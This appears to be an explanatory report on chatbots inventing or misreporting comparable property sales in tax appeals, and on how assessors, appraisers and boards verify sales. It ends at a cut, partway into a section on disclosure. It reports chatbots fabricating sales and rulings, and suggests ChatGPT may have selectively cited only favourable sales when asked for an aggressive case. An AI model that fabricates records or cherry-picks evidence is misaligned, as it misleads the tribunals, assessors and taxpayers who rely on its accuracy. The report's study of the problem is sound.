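A chatbot that searches the web or reads uploaded documents can tie each statement to one of those sources, which is called grounding. Grounding should make invention less common, but even tools built around it still make errors.

An earlier generation of legal research tools retrieved real rulings and wrote answers from them, but still hallucinated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the tools' hallucination rates at 17% to 33%. Those rates are now mainly of historical interest. They also include errors other than invented rulings, since a tool can retrieve a real ruling and misreport what the court held. The equivalent in a property tax appeal would be a real sale with the wrong price, or a sale between relatives that the model describes as arm's-length.

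*Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) describes a newer audit of news answers, in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. On a broader measure, 90% of the election answers failed, but it also counted bias and poor choice of sources, so it is a less useful measure of accuracy. The 36% is a rate per answer, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error. As with election news, the relevant facts about house sales are often recent, but sales get much less coverage, so a chatbot may find nothing to correct a bad guess.

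Language models seem to do better when given the right data. In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) supplied details such as a property's size and amenities, and the models used them to produce meaningful price estimates. Traditional machine-learning methods remained strong on accuracy. The language models' explanations of their estimates broadly agreed with those of the leading statistical models, but Geerts and colleagues advised caution in interpreting those explanations.

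The Paperless Agent saw a similar change when it supplied data for another home. ChatGPT estimated $660,000 to $685,000 from the address alone, and $640,000 after the firm added the listing sheet and a full professional valuation. The firm took this as evidence that better data gives better answers. That may be true, but ChatGPT could have reached $640,000 largely by following the professional valuation.

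Jim Wang, a Maryland homeowner who runs a personal finance website, tried the same approach in a real appeal and described it in Wallet Hacks' *How I Used ChatGPT to Contest My Property Taxes*. In early 2026 he asked the state for the worksheet behind his $1.3 million assessment and the list of comparable sales it had used, and gave both to ChatGPT. ChatGPT drafted an appeal with the requested value left blank and offered figures ranging from conservative to aggressive. Wang chose an aggressive figure and asked it to cite three to five sales.

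The final text listed five, at about $775,000, $850,000, $900,000, $1,050,000 and $1,100,000, and gave $1,160,000 as the requested assessment. For about 15 minutes' work, he got a $25,000 reduction, which cut his tax by $362.50.

The appeal was still weak as evidence. ChatGPT gave the month and a rounded price for each sale but no address, so the assessor would have had to work out which properties it meant. This also makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT copied the list correctly. All five prices, which averaged $935,000, were below the value Wang requested. If the houses were comparable, they supported a much bigger cut; otherwise, the appeal needed to adjust for the differences, which it didn't do.

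ChatGPT had the state's list of sales, so it had little need to invent any. But Wang had asked for an aggressive case, and ChatGPT could easily have built one from real sales by leaving out those that weakened it. Wang did not publish the full list, so outsiders can't tell whether it did this.

Choosing only the cheapest comparable sales can lower a value estimate substantially. If 20 equally comparable sales are spaced evenly from $450,000 to $545,000, their median is $497,500, while the median of the cheapest five is $460,000, or about 7.5% lower. Each of those five would match the register exactly and could be a fair comparison on its own, so a reviewer would find the problem only by looking at the other 15. People did this long before chatbots, and an assessor can also skew the estimate upward by picking the most expensive sales.

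### What the counts of court cases leave out

Counts of AI errors in legal filings include many more cases than any of the property tests, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin had identified 912 by early 2026, and the total had more than doubled by October.

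Calculating a rate from these caught cases would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI. If 2,000 decisions came from 20,000 such filings, at least 10% of the filings contained an invention, but if they came from 2 million, the known share would be only 0.1%, and the true share could be much higher because of inventions that nobody caught. The rapid growth in caught cases might mean that more people use AI, that more opponents and judges check for errors, or that more of them report what they find.

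The totals also vary by source. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 US cases in Charlotin's database, about 60% of them involving self-represented parties. Lexis and Westlaw, the two main commercial databases of US law, had attached warnings to fewer decisions, 889 and 797 respectively. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that by December 2025 he was adding five or six cases a day, up from two or three in September, and that keeping up was starting to feel like too much.

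In Canada, Slaw reported more than 166 decisions about fictitious rulings up to June 2026, and 28 about other misuse of AI. A ruling is quick to look up, but checking a quotation means reading the decision, and checking a piece of evidence may mean finding the original document or a witness. Part of the gap presumably comes from this difference in effort, so the counts don't reliably show how often models invent rulings compared with making other errors.

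### A study that would measure the rate

A direct study would not be especially hard to run. Researchers would choose a place whose open register includes sale prices, then randomly sample homes from areas with many sales and areas with few. They would ask several named models for five comparable sales for each home, under four conditions.

| | Neutral request | One-sided request |
| --- | --- | --- |
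| Without the register | Estimate the home's value on the valuation date and cite five sales | Argue that the assessment is too high and cite five sales |
| With the register | The same request, plus the sales file | The same request, plus the sales file |

Comparing the rows would show how much access to the records helps, and comparing the columns would show how much asking for one side of the case matters. A third row could test chatbots that search the web, since many owners will use those. The researchers would run each prompt several times, because Pullman & Comley's practitioners got different answers when they repeated the same prompt. They would also count refusals and short lists, so that a model gets credit for naming two real sales instead of five doubtful ones.

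The researchers would match every cited sale to the register by address, date and price, and count invented, altered and unsuitable records separately. Some real sales would fail to match because registers have gaps and addresses can be spelled in different ways. The researchers could estimate how many by running sales they know to be genuine through the same process. They could detect selective use by comparing the median of the cited sales with the median of all eligible sales nearby.

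Tests of how often models invent sales should report the share of appeals with at least one invented sale as well as the rate per sale, because a low rate per sale can still affect many appeals. If each sale independently has a 5% chance of being invented, an appeal that cites five sales has about a 23% chance of including at least one invented sale, and an appeal that cites ten has about a 40% chance. One of Artificial Analysis's tests of legal work takes a similar approach, giving no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination even if it meets every other requirement.

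A small study could find no invented sales even if models sometimes invent them. If models invented 3% of the sales they cited, a sample of 100 would still contain no invented sales about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, then, finding none in 100 can't rule out rates up to about 3%. At that rate, about 14% of appeals citing five sales would include at least one invented sale. To rule out rates above about 1%, researchers would need to check about 300 sales and find none invented.

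These calculations treat each sale as independent, but inventions probably cluster. A chatbot may make up the whole list if it finds no sales data, and nothing if it finds a good source. In the extreme case, where every list is either entirely invented or entirely genuine, a 5% rate per sale would affect only 5% of appeals instead of 23%. But if 100 sales from 20 appeals were checked and all were genuine, they would then count as only 20 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Sampling a few sales from each of many homes would therefore be better than sampling many sales from a few homes.

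## How do assessors and appraisers verify a sale?

Before assessors use recorded sales to value other properties, they verify them, mostly by checking whether each price reflects the market. It may not if, for example, the buyer was the seller's daughter or the price included a tractor. Assessors seldom need to check whether a sale took place, because they usually learn of it from a deed or an official form. When a list of sales comes from a chatbot, the first step has to be confirming that each sale took place.

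### From deed to usable sale

The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) is a professional body for government officials who value property for tax. Its *Standard on Verification and Adjustment of Sales* (2020, replacing the 2010 edition) describes how an assessor's office should handle a sale. Suppose a house in Indiana sells for $430,000 on October 1, and the county currently assesses it at $400,000.

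The county receives a deed and a sales disclosure form. The buyer and seller use the form to report the parcel number, the date, the price, the estimated value of any personal property (movable things such as furniture), and any family or business relationship between them. Under the Indiana Administrative Code's *Verification requirements*, the county assessor must keep and verify all the forms the office receives and finish by February 1.

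The form matters because a deed often doesn't state the real price. Many deeds give it as one dollar plus other unspecified consideration, and IAAO advises assessors to ignore such figures. But a deed is the best evidence of the date, and a warranty deed, in which the seller guarantees the title, usually accompanies a usable sale. A sale by quitclaim deed is more doubtful, because the seller hands over whatever rights they have without guaranteeing the title.

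The assessor then matches the sale to a parcel, using the parcel's unique number and legal description. A mistake here would attach the $430,000 price to another house's floor area and age. Matching also catches sales entered twice and land split from a larger parcel.

Verifying a sale can be slow. *The 3 p.m. Problem* (Jarvis, 2026), an article in IAAO's magazine, describes a typical county office as having six computer systems with different identifiers for the same property. Jarvis runs a company that sells AI tools to assessors, so he has a reason to emphasize the problem.

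The office should also record the house as it was on the day of the sale. If the buyer later adds a bathroom, the price is still good evidence of what people pay for a house without the addition. But it would be misleading to compare that price with an assessment that includes the new bathroom.

Next, the assessor looks for signs that the sale was not at arm's length. IAAO presumes that every sale is usable unless the assessor can document a reason to reject it. The table shows how IAAO treats some common problem cases.

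| Kind of sale | Usual treatment |
| --- | --- |
| Between close relatives | Excluded, unless the property was on the open market and sold at a price any buyer might have paid |
| Forced by a court order | Always excluded |
| By a bank, often after a foreclosure | Excluded, unless such sales make up more than 20% of the local market |
| At an auction with no minimum price | Excluded |
| Several parcels at once, to or from a large company or fund | Excluded |
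| To the owner of the property next door | Usable, unless there are signs that the buyer paid an unusual price, such as more than the seller asked |

If the form is thorough and raises no concerns, the assessor usually doesn't need to contact anyone. Otherwise, the office writes to, phones or visits the people involved. Letters are cheap but slow, while personal interviews get more reliable answers but cost the most. IAAO recommends finishing verification within three months of the sale, while people still remember the details.

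The right person to ask depends on the sale. If a house sold by word of mouth, the seller knows how widely the news spread, but the buyer probably doesn't. For an auction, the auctioneer is the best person to call. IAAO also advises putting more effort into verifying a sale where sales are scarce, the property is unusual or the price looks odd. In the example, suppose the form lists $10,000 of furniture and the buyer confirms this by telephone.

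The assessor can also compare the assessment with the price. One simple approach is to investigate any sale where the assessment is less than 50% or more than 150% of the price. In this sale the ratio is 93%, so it would not be investigated. If a clerk had dropped a zero and typed $43,000, the ratio would be 930% and the sale would be flagged. If the clerk had instead swapped two digits and typed $403,000, the ratio would be 99%, which is closer to 100% than the true ratio. The test finds gross errors and unusual deals, but it would miss most altered records with a plausible price.

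IAAO warns against rejecting a sale during verification only because its ratio is unusual. An assessor who rejected every sale whose price didn't match the assessment would make the assessments look more accurate than they were.

After the checks, the assessor marks the sale as accepted or rejected and gives a reason. The Tennessee Comptroller's *Sales Data Collection and Verification Manual* lists codes for this and includes a reference list of deed types and a sample questionnaire for homes and farms.

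The last step is to adjust the price. Subtracting the value of the furniture leaves $420,000 for the house. If the valuation date is January 1 and local prices were rising by 0.5% a month, three months of growth add 1.5%, which brings the price to $426,300. The assessor can then use the sale to help value similar houses.

### Starting from the claim instead

In the Indiana example, the deed started the process. The form and the telephone call were meant to answer other questions, but they also confirmed the sale. A sale invented by a chatbot has no deed, so it would never enter the process, and an assessor could verify every recorded sale in the county without coming across it.

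A reviewer has to follow the steps in a different order when checking a party's list of sales. Suppose an owner's appeal cites "118 Maple Street, sold October 1 for $380,000". The reviewer would look up the address in the assessment roll to get the parcel number, then search for a deed to that parcel from around October 1. If there is one, the reviewer would compare the cited price with the price on the disclosure form, and only then ask whether the buyer and seller were related or the price included furniture.

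The step where the check fails suggests whether the record is invented, altered or unsuitable. The assessor's own file of coded sales is very useful for spotting unsuitable records because it may already give the reason for rejecting the sale. It also lists the similar sales that the owner left out.

A failed search doesn't prove that anyone invented the sale, because registers have gaps. IAAO describes one cause, the land contract, in which a buyer pays in instalments and the seller keeps the title until the buyer finishes paying. The parties often don't record the contract, so the deed may not appear until years after they agreed the price. Some places don't require people to record deeds at all.

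A reviewer who can't find a sale should ask for its deed or document number before drawing a conclusion. A chatbot can invent a document number as easily as a price, but the reviewer can quickly expose a false number by looking it up, because it leads to the wrong deed or to none.

IAAO's presumption that sales are usable also needs care when applied to an owner's list of sales, because an invented sale would stand until somebody disproved it. The presumption makes sense for sales from a register, where the main danger is that an assessor will discard inconvenient ones.

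Under the IAAO standard, assessors may exclude sales with data that are "incomplete, unverifiable, or suspect". They should also verify information from outside sources, such as estate agents and listing services, and note how reliable each source is. An assessor could reasonably treat an owner's list as another outside source. But IAAO wrote these rules for building a database of sales, so an office that follows them may still have no routine for checking evidence in an appeal.

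### What an appraiser has to verify and sign

An appraiser who values a single house for an owner or a bank works with far fewer sales than an office that processes every deed in a county. The appraiser may pick three to six comparable sales, often from a listing database.

In the United States, appraisers follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP). The Appraisal Standards Board, part of the non-profit Appraisal Foundation, writes them. The changes in the board's *Summary of Actions for 2024 USPAP* (2023) took effect on January 1, 2024. USPAP requires appraisers to collect, verify and analyse the information they need for a credible result. It doesn't prescribe a method, so an appraiser might confirm one sale with the agent and another from the deed.

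Under USPAP, every appraisal report must include a signed certification that its statements of fact are true to the best of the appraiser's knowledge and belief. The appraiser must also keep a work file with the data and documents that support the conclusions, generally for at least five years. If a comparable turns out not to exist, an investigator can check the file to see where it came from.

State boards check appraisers' work files. The Alabama Real Estate Appraisers Board's *July 9 2026 Disciplinary Report* (2026) describes an appraiser who received a public reprimand and paid a $1,400 fine because the work file didn't support seven adjustments in a valuation, including those for floor area, the garage and the fireplace. The assessor's consultant in *Riester* had a similar problem. As far as the report shows, the sales in the Alabama case were real, so the case is evidence that boards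 enforce the record-keeping rule, not that they catch invented sales.

A signature doesn't verify anything by itself, and the reports with fabricated citations in *Riddle Aggregates* came from an appraiser. The certification does give an appraiser a strong reason to check, and it makes clear who is responsible for errors. Similarly, a California appraiser who signs a review of another appraiser's work accepts responsibility for that review, according to the California Bureau of Real Estate Appraisers' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

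Valuers in many other countries use the International Valuation Standards. The edition that took effect in January 2025 has a chapter on data and inputs that makes the valuer responsible for choosing them. The chapter lists accuracy, completeness and traceability to the original source among the qualities of good data. A chatbot's table of sales with no register as its source would not be traceable, even if every price were correct.

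### Professional rules on AI

The main US guidance is Advisory Opinion 41, on the use of technology in appraisals. The Appraisal Standards Board adopted it in April 2026, according to an Appraisal Foundation newsletter in the public papers of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026). The opinion covers statistical software, automated valuation models, which estimate a property's value from data, and generative AI such as chatbots. An advisory opinion illustrates how existing rules apply and doesn't add new ones.

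The board published two drafts before the final version. TALCB, the Texas appraiser regulator, stressed in its summary of the first draft that an appraiser who relies on a tool remains fully responsible for the result. Under that draft, the credibility of an analysis depends on the relevance and quality of its data, regardless of the size of the dataset or the sophistication of the software. The draft also called for reports and work files with enough information to explain the analysis and the data behind it.

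In the second draft, the board clarified that appraisers need not reverse-engineer a tool's internal workings, according to the National Association of Appraisers' *NAA Newsletter April 2026* (2026). They do need to understand the tool's method well enough to judge whether its results are credible, according to Hogan (2026) in *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers*. Hogan is chief appraiser at Valligent, a valuation company, and argues that the opinion supports the company's approach, so he has a reason to favor it.

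Looking up the deed seems to be enough to catch an invented sale. An appraiser can't find out why a chatbot produced "118 Maple Street", but doesn't need to know that to check whether the sale took place. A chatbot's estimate that a garage adds $15,000 is harder to check without knowing how the chatbot arrived at it.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a London-based professional body, has gone further and made rules specifically for AI. Its *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025) took effect on March 9, 2026 and applies worldwide. When RICS launched the standard, it explained that the document combines mandatory requirements with best practice and that firms must have clear policies on matters such as how they use data.

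*New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (Ward, 2026) describes the new RICS standard as a conduct standard that leaves out technical detail and that RICS will review regularly. RICS argues in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* that the surveyor must answer for the result because an AI system can't take that responsibility.

Similarly, under the International Valuation Standards, a model's output can't count as a compliant valuation unless a valuer has applied professional judgement to it.

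The American Society of Appraisers offers less strict guidance. It tells its members to proofread AI-generated text diligently, and recommends a sentence for reports disclosing that AI generated parts of the text and that the appraiser reviewed and accepted all of it. Proofreading alone would be a poor way to catch invented sales, because a false row in a table of comparables has no spelling mistakes and may look more orderly than a real one.

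IAAO approved its verification standard in April 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, and the standard has no section on evidence from chatbots. The association's first strategic priority, adopted in January 2026, is to become a recognised leader in the use of advanced technology and AI (IAAO, 2026).

So far, IAAO's work on AI has mostly concerned what it can do for assessors. Its AI task force tested several machine-learning methods on property data from Belfast, Eindhoven and Adams County in the United States. The task force reported in *A comparative study on artificial intelligence based automated valuation models* (2026) that methods combining many simple models consistently beat traditional regression. In October 2026, IAAO's programme included a session called *Using ChatGPT to Build Defensible Market Adjustments* (2026), for assessors who can't afford a specialist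 modeller.

These projects may well improve assessments, but neither covers what an assessor should do when an owner's evidence comes from a chatbot. The task force saw its findings as support for developing industry guidance on generative AI in assessment, so IAAO may address this later.

### Who has to follow these rules

IAAO's standards are voluntary unless a government adopts them. The Idaho Administrative Code's *Incorporation by Reference* makes the 2020 verification standard part of the state's property tax rules. Indiana has also adopted IAAO standards, but as of September 2024 the Indiana Administrative Code still cited the 2010 edition of the verification standard. An assessor there could be following state law while using guidance that IAAO replaced in 2020.

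USPAP has more force than the RICS AI standard, which RICS can enforce only against its members and the firms it regulates. Federal law requires USPAP for appraisals in many mortgage transactions, and the Virginia Real Estate Appraiser Board's *Real Estate Appraiser Board Rules and Regulations* cite that law as background to the state's own rules. State boards can discipline appraisers who break USPAP, as Alabama's did. Many states also apply USPAP's standards for mass valuation to assessors.

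None of these requirements apply to homeowners. An owner who copies five sales from a chatbot into an appeal has no professional duty to verify them and doesn't have to sign an appraiser's certification or keep a work file. Any duty to check would have to come from the tribunal's own rules or from general laws against false statements.

Owners can still use the standards. IAAO allows people to reproduce its standards for property tax hearings, and advises anyone citing one to include its approval date. For example, an owner could cite the passage on sales by banks to argue that the assessor wrongly rejected a foreclosure sale in an area with many of them.

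The professional rules can also apply to an owner's list if an appraiser adopts it. The appraiser must verify the five sales before signing a report that uses them as comparables, even if the owner and a chatbot did all the searching.

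## Would an invented sale be caught in an appeal?

An assessor who looked up every address and deed should catch most invented sales, but in many appeals nobody is required to check. Nobody appears to have published a detection rate, so the best evidence comes from how appeals work and from a few decisions in which someone did check the sales.

### The assessor looks first

The assessor is most likely to notice an invented sale, because the office usually keeps a file of local sales and must defend its valuation. A June 2026 case from Carstairs, a small town in Alberta, illustrates this kind of check. Daniel Beausoleil thought his bungalow was worth about $526,000, but the town's assessor had valued it at $616,000. A board based in Red Deer heard the complaint.

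According to the Central Alberta Regional Assessment Review Board's *Local Assessment Review Board Decision* (2026), Beausoleil first sent the assessor a licensed estate agent's market analysis with three sales. The assessor rejected all three because they took place after the valuation date, July 1, 2025. Beausoleil then sent five sales, and the assessor rejected one of them for the same reason.

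These records were real but unsuitable, and the assessor found the fault by comparing dates. The same check would probably have exposed an invented sale sooner, because the assessor would have found no record of it.

Beausoleil's favourite comparable was a house at 311 Carriage Lane Drive, which he said had sold for $511,000. He admitted that he had filed no proof of the sale. A sale invented by a chatbot would have looked much the same in his filing. But the assessor had used the same house as a comparable and filed its land title registration, so the board could see that the sale was real.

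Another house had sold twice, in December 2023 and November 2025. The assessor cited the first sale and Beausoleil the second, and the board used only the first because the second came after the valuation date. A reviewer who confirmed only that the house had sold could easily have matched the wrong sale.

The decision itself gives the assessment as $616,000 in some places and $612,000 in others, and it puts number 311 on both Carriage Lane Drive and Carriage Lane Place. Ordinary slips like these can cause a mismatch with the register.

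The assessor also needs time to check the evidence. Beausoleil brought an extra document to the hearing, four days after the deadline, and the board refused to admit it after the assessor objected that he had never seen it. In British Columbia, owners can upload evidence the day before a panel hearing, which leaves the assessor much less time to look up five unfamiliar sales.

### Which errors would a lookup catch?

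The table shows which check should expose each error, based on what registers contain. Nobody has measured how often reviewers make these checks.

| Error in the owner's list | Check that should expose it | How it could get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The address does not exist | Search the assessment roll for the parcel | Nobody searches, or the reviewer assumes a typing error |
| The house exists but did not sell | Search for a deed from around the cited date | The reviewer stops after finding the house |
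| The sale is real but the price is wrong | Compare the price with the transfer declaration | The price is secret, or the difference looks trivial |
| The sale is real but the house's condition is wrong | Inspect the house, or find photographs from the time of sale | The assessor's record card is vague or out of date |
| The sale came after the valuation date | Compare the dates | The list also gives a false date |
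| The rent or private offer is invented | Ask for the lease or the written offer | No register covers it |

An invented address is the easiest false detail to expose. The Municipality of Anchorage's *Real Property Appeal Form* has spaces for the parcel number, address and date of each comparable sale. If a chatbot makes up a parcel number, it will belong to a different property or to none.

Catching a false sale of a real house takes a second search. A model could easily invent a sale of a house that exists but last changed hands twenty years ago. The address would pass the parcel lookup, and only a search for the deed would reveal the problem.

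A house's condition is much harder to check. Beausoleil had judged the other houses from the street, so he couldn't say whether any needed repairs like his own. If a chatbot had described one as "fully renovated", no one could have disproved it from the deed or the price. The assessor might have had an inspection report, but it could have been years old.

Commercial appeals often depend on rents, and landlords generally don't file leases in a public register. Under the Municipality of Anchorage's *Procedures*, part of the city's code, an owner can also ask for evidence about income-producing property to be kept confidential. If the evidence is confidential, a neighbouring landlord who knew the real rent wouldn't see a false one, although the assessor and the board would.

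### What one invented sale would do to the value

The three genuine sales from the earlier example had adjusted prices of $515,000, $525,000 and $520,200, and the assessment was $520,000. Suppose a chatbot replaces Sale B with an invented sale at an adjusted price of $455,000, then replaces Sale C with another at $460,000.

| Sales in the appeal | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C, all genuine | $520,067 | $520,200 |
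| A and C, plus one invented sale | $496,733 | $515,000 |
| A, plus two invented sales | $476,667 | $460,000 |

With one invented sale, the mean supports a cut of $23,267, but the median supports only $5,000. The median changes little because it is still the price of a genuine sale. With two invented sales out of three, the median is an invented price and supports a cut of $60,000.

A longer list gives more protection. With five sales, the median stays within the range of the genuine prices if at most two are invented. But no method of averaging will help if a chatbot invents the whole list.

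The invented $455,000 sale is also $60,000 below the next price, so a careful reader might look it up for that reason alone. An invented sale at $505,000 would attract less attention, but it would lower the mean only to $513,400 and support a cut of $6,600. The more ordinary a single invented sale looks, the less harm it tends to do, though several such sales could add up.

A board might not follow the mean or the median. In the Carstairs case, the board calculated a mean of $606,975 and a median of $626,100 for the four sales it accepted. It then reasoned that Beausoleil's house should be worth more than the average because it was larger than all four. An invented sale could shift a judgement like that by more or less than it shifts the mean or median.

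The tax at stake is often small. Jim Wang, the Maryland homeowner who used ChatGPT for his appeal, saved $362.50 on a $25,000 reduction. At the same rate, a $23,267 reduction would save about $337, so an assessor has little reason to spend half a day disproving one sale.

### Settlements and crowded boards

Many appeals end before any board sees the evidence. Anchorage, Alaska, had 455 appeals in 2025, and the assessor and the owner settled 389 of them without scheduling a hearing, according to the Municipality of Anchorage's *2026 Property Appraisal Annual Valuation Report* (2026). Those settlements lowered the value in 331 cases, or 73% of all appeals. Under the city's code, an agreement on value ends the appeal.

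If the assessor had missed an invented sale in one of those 389 settled cases, no panel would have had a chance to catch it. The settlements weren't necessarily careless, because the assessor probably knows more about local sales than the panel does, and many reductions may have only corrected a wrong floor area. The figures don't show why the assessor agreed to the reductions.

The next year was far busier. By March 11, 2026, Anchorage had 1,953 appeals and had filled only nine of the 21 seats on the board that hears them, according to the Anchorage Assembly's *Assembly Leadership Seeks Experts to Review 2026 Property Valuation Appeals* (2026). The board's chair, Ian Moore, estimated that two sessions a day, with three members each, would not clear the appeals until November 12.

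Board members are volunteers. The Assembly's chair called them "a panel of your neighbors" in a report on the Anchorage Assembly's *Assembly Leadership* page. The Assembly appointed twelve more in March, which filled every seat. By mid-September, appeals had reached 1,990 and the board had completed 118 hearings, nearly double its usual 63, according to Alaska News' *Anchorage assessment appeals hit a record* (2026). An AI system drafted that article from an Assembly resolution, and an editor reviewed it. Hearings had therefore covered about 6% of the year's appeals.

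None of these accounts gives AI as a cause of the surge. The Anchorage Assembly attributed it to concerns about the 2026 assessments. The assessor changed the model for residential property that year, merging some market areas and construction grades. Values rose an average of 3.5% for single-family homes and 11.6% for four-unit buildings. In the neighbouring Matanuska-Susitna Borough, Mat-Su Sentinel's *Appeals spike in Mat-Su as property values climb* linked a smaller rise in appeals to higher values and more publicity. Some owners in both places may have used chatbots, but there is no published count.

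A hearing leaves little time to examine a sale. In Anchorage, each side gets five minutes for evidence and argument unless the presiding officer allows more. The panel must decide "based solely on the evidence submitted", which seems to stop a member from looking up a doubtful address at home. But members can question either side, so one could ask the owner for a deed number.

Cook County, which includes Chicago, has a much larger caseload. Its Board of Review processed more than 290,000 appeals for the 2025 tax year, according to *Appealing to Reason* (2026), a report by the Chicago advocacy group Impact for Equity. If every appeal cited five sales and each took a minute to look up, the work would take about 24,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly twelve people. Software could match addresses to parcels much faster. Impact for Equity found that it isn't always clear how the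 board's analysts review appeals, so owners can't tell whether anyone does these lookups now.

Smaller places have fewer appeals but may also have fewer staff. Rinehart (2025) writes in *The AI Revolution in Property Tax Assessment* that many small municipalities can't afford enough assessors. He expects AI valuation systems to fill in owners' appeal forms with relevant comparable sales. If those systems draw on real sales data, they should invent far fewer sales than a chatbot working from memory, and checking would matter less.

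An assessor may also choose which appeals to fight. *Assessor's Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* (Cook County Assessor's Office, July 2026) reports that several data centres and other large commercial properties won only minor reductions after the office defended its values. It does not compare these results with appeals the office left undefended. Still, an office with limited staff would sensibly defend its value for a data centre before its value for a bungalow, and an invented sale in the bungalow's appeal might then go unanswered.

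The Okotoks Local Assessment Review Board (2026), also in Alberta, explained the province's rules in a June decision. The owner must first offer some evidence that the assessment is wrong. The municipality must then answer it or risk losing, although the owner still has to persuade the board. An invented sale might pass as "some evidence" if nobody challenged it. The board doesn't have to take an owner's evidence at face value, but it would need a reason to doubt it, and it might not find one in a tidy table of sales.

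### When the mistake is the assessor's

Owners also have to check the assessor's evidence, and they know their own homes best. In the Okotoks case, Angela Boland disputed an assessment of $734,000. The assessor defended it in his brief, but after reading her rebuttal he corrected the property's record, taking account of her undeveloped basement, and recommended $709,000. The Okotoks Local Assessment Review Board accepted the new figure but declined to lower it to the $687,000 she wanted.

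An owner is much less likely to spot an error about somebody else's home. Axios' *The headache of appealing Cook County property tax assessments* describes how one of its reporters appealed the assessment of a small condo in a 122-year-old building. The assessor's office denied the appeal partly because a comparable condo had sold for more. The office's records listed the comparable as being in a century-old building with three flats, but it was actually in a 21-year-old building and was much bigger and fancier.

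The analyst had no record of the newer building, so checking the sale against the office's own data would have reinforced the mistake. A search for a photograph would have exposed it, but the assessor's chief of staff told Axios that analysts spent an average of 7.5 minutes on each appeal and would have to do such a search for every property or for none.

The reporter saw the comparable because she was writing about the system. Other owners had to file a public records request to see the evidence behind a denial. The county's assessments have become much more accurate in recent years, according to Impact for Equity, so the same mistake may now be less common. But owners can't find a mistake in a comparable they can't see. Anchorage's code is more helpful because it requires the municipality to give owners the reasonably pertinent documents they request.

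In Alaska, the assessor may not have sale prices either. Buyers and sellers don't have to disclose them to any public official, so assessors rely on voluntary reports, private data and appeals, according to the Alaska Municipal League's *Resolution #2026-05* (2025). Expensive homes and commercial buildings are the least likely to have a reported price, so an altered price is probably hardest to catch for those properties.

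If assessors collect prices from appeals, an invented price that nobody checks could enter their files and help set the assessments of other homes. The Alaska Municipal League wants municipalities to consider pooling their sales data across the state, including evidence from appeals. That would give assessors more sales to check against, but it could also spread a false price to more offices. There is no report of this happening, and verifying each sale before adding it to the pool should keep out most false prices.

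### How the burden of proof limits the damage

An invented sale can fail as evidence even if nobody realises it is invented. In the Carstairs case, Beausoleil had not adjusted his sale prices to the valuation date. The board gave no weight to his sales unless the assessor had used them too and supplied an adjusted price. It never had to ask whether the other sales had taken place, and an invented one among them would have received no weight either.

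Boland's evidence had similar gaps. She had no appraisal, no analysis of sales adjusted for time and no estimate of what her ageing roof and windows would cost to replace. She cited real assessments of $684,000 to $694,000 for four nearby houses, but all four were smaller than hers. The board calculated that they were assessed at $304 to $331 per square foot, compared with $290 for hers, so the comparison didn't prove her case.

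Anchorage's rules also favour the existing value when the evidence is weak. The owner has the burden of proof, and an appeal fails unless two panel members vote for it. The panel can consider second-hand evidence only if it has adequate guarantees of trustworthiness and proves the point better than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. A chatbot's table of sales would be unlikely to meet that standard if the owner could have got the closing documents.

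This protection depends partly on owners preparing their cases badly. A chatbot that invents a sale can just as easily add a time adjustment. If the $455,000 sale came with plausible adjustments for its date, garage and floor area, a board would have less reason to discount it. Better-looking evidence could therefore make undetected inventions more harmful, even if models invented sales no more often.

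The burden of proof also doesn't correct the assessor's mistakes. If an owner can't find out that a comparable condo is about 80 years newer than the records show, a presumption in the assessor's favour will tend to preserve the error. No tribunal applies the burden in a settlement, so the assessor has to decide how much proof to demand.

### A test with planted records

Researchers could measure the detection rate by planting false sales in copies of old appeals. A tribunal would lend them closed files with the names removed. The researchers would add one error to some copies, such as a house that doesn't exist, a real house that didn't sell, or a genuine sale with the wrong price, and leave the rest unchanged. Assessors and board members who had never seen the files would review them with their usual data and time limits.

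Closed files would be better than live appeals, because planting a false sale in a live case would deceive the tribunal and might change somebody's tax. But reviewers who know about the test would look harder than usual, so the measured detection rate would probably be too high. The researchers could reduce this effect by spreading the files over several months and leaving most of them unaltered.

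They would record who caught each error, at what stage and how long it took. They would also give the clean and altered copies of each file to different reviewers and compare the reviewers' values. A reviewer who missed an invented sale but gave it no weight would count as a failure in the detection rate, even though the sale didn't affect the value. Comparing the values would show how much the burden of proof helps.

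The researchers should also vary the information reviewers get. Some reviewers would see sale prices and others only deeds, as may happen in Alaska. Only some files would include a reply from the assessor. The researchers could run the same files through a simple program that matches each sale to the register, to see how much of the checking needs a person.

The test would need a fair number of files. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be about 50% to 70%. Measuring five kinds of error that precisely would take 500 planted errors, so a first study might cover only invented sales and altered prices.

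The clean files matter because reviewers can flag genuine sales by mistake. Suppose owners cite 10,000 sales and 200 are invented. If reviewers catch 90% of the invented sales and wrongly flag 3% of the genuine ones, they will flag 180 invented sales and 294 genuine ones. Most of the owners under suspicion would have cited a genuine sale, perhaps with a misspelled street name.

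## What must a party who uses AI now disclose or prove?

Tribunals could reduce the checking that assessors have to do by making parties verify the sales they cite, but few have rules requiring this. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that 167 of the 249 (67%) had no policy on AI. Only 19 required parties to disclose that they had used it, and six banned some uses. In the largest group of policies, courts and tribunals only tell people to be careful and to verify their citations.

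British Columbia has AI rules for both tribunals that hear assessment appeals, and both sets of rules cover facts as well as law. This matters because checking citations would not catch an invented property sale.

### Disclosing the use of AI

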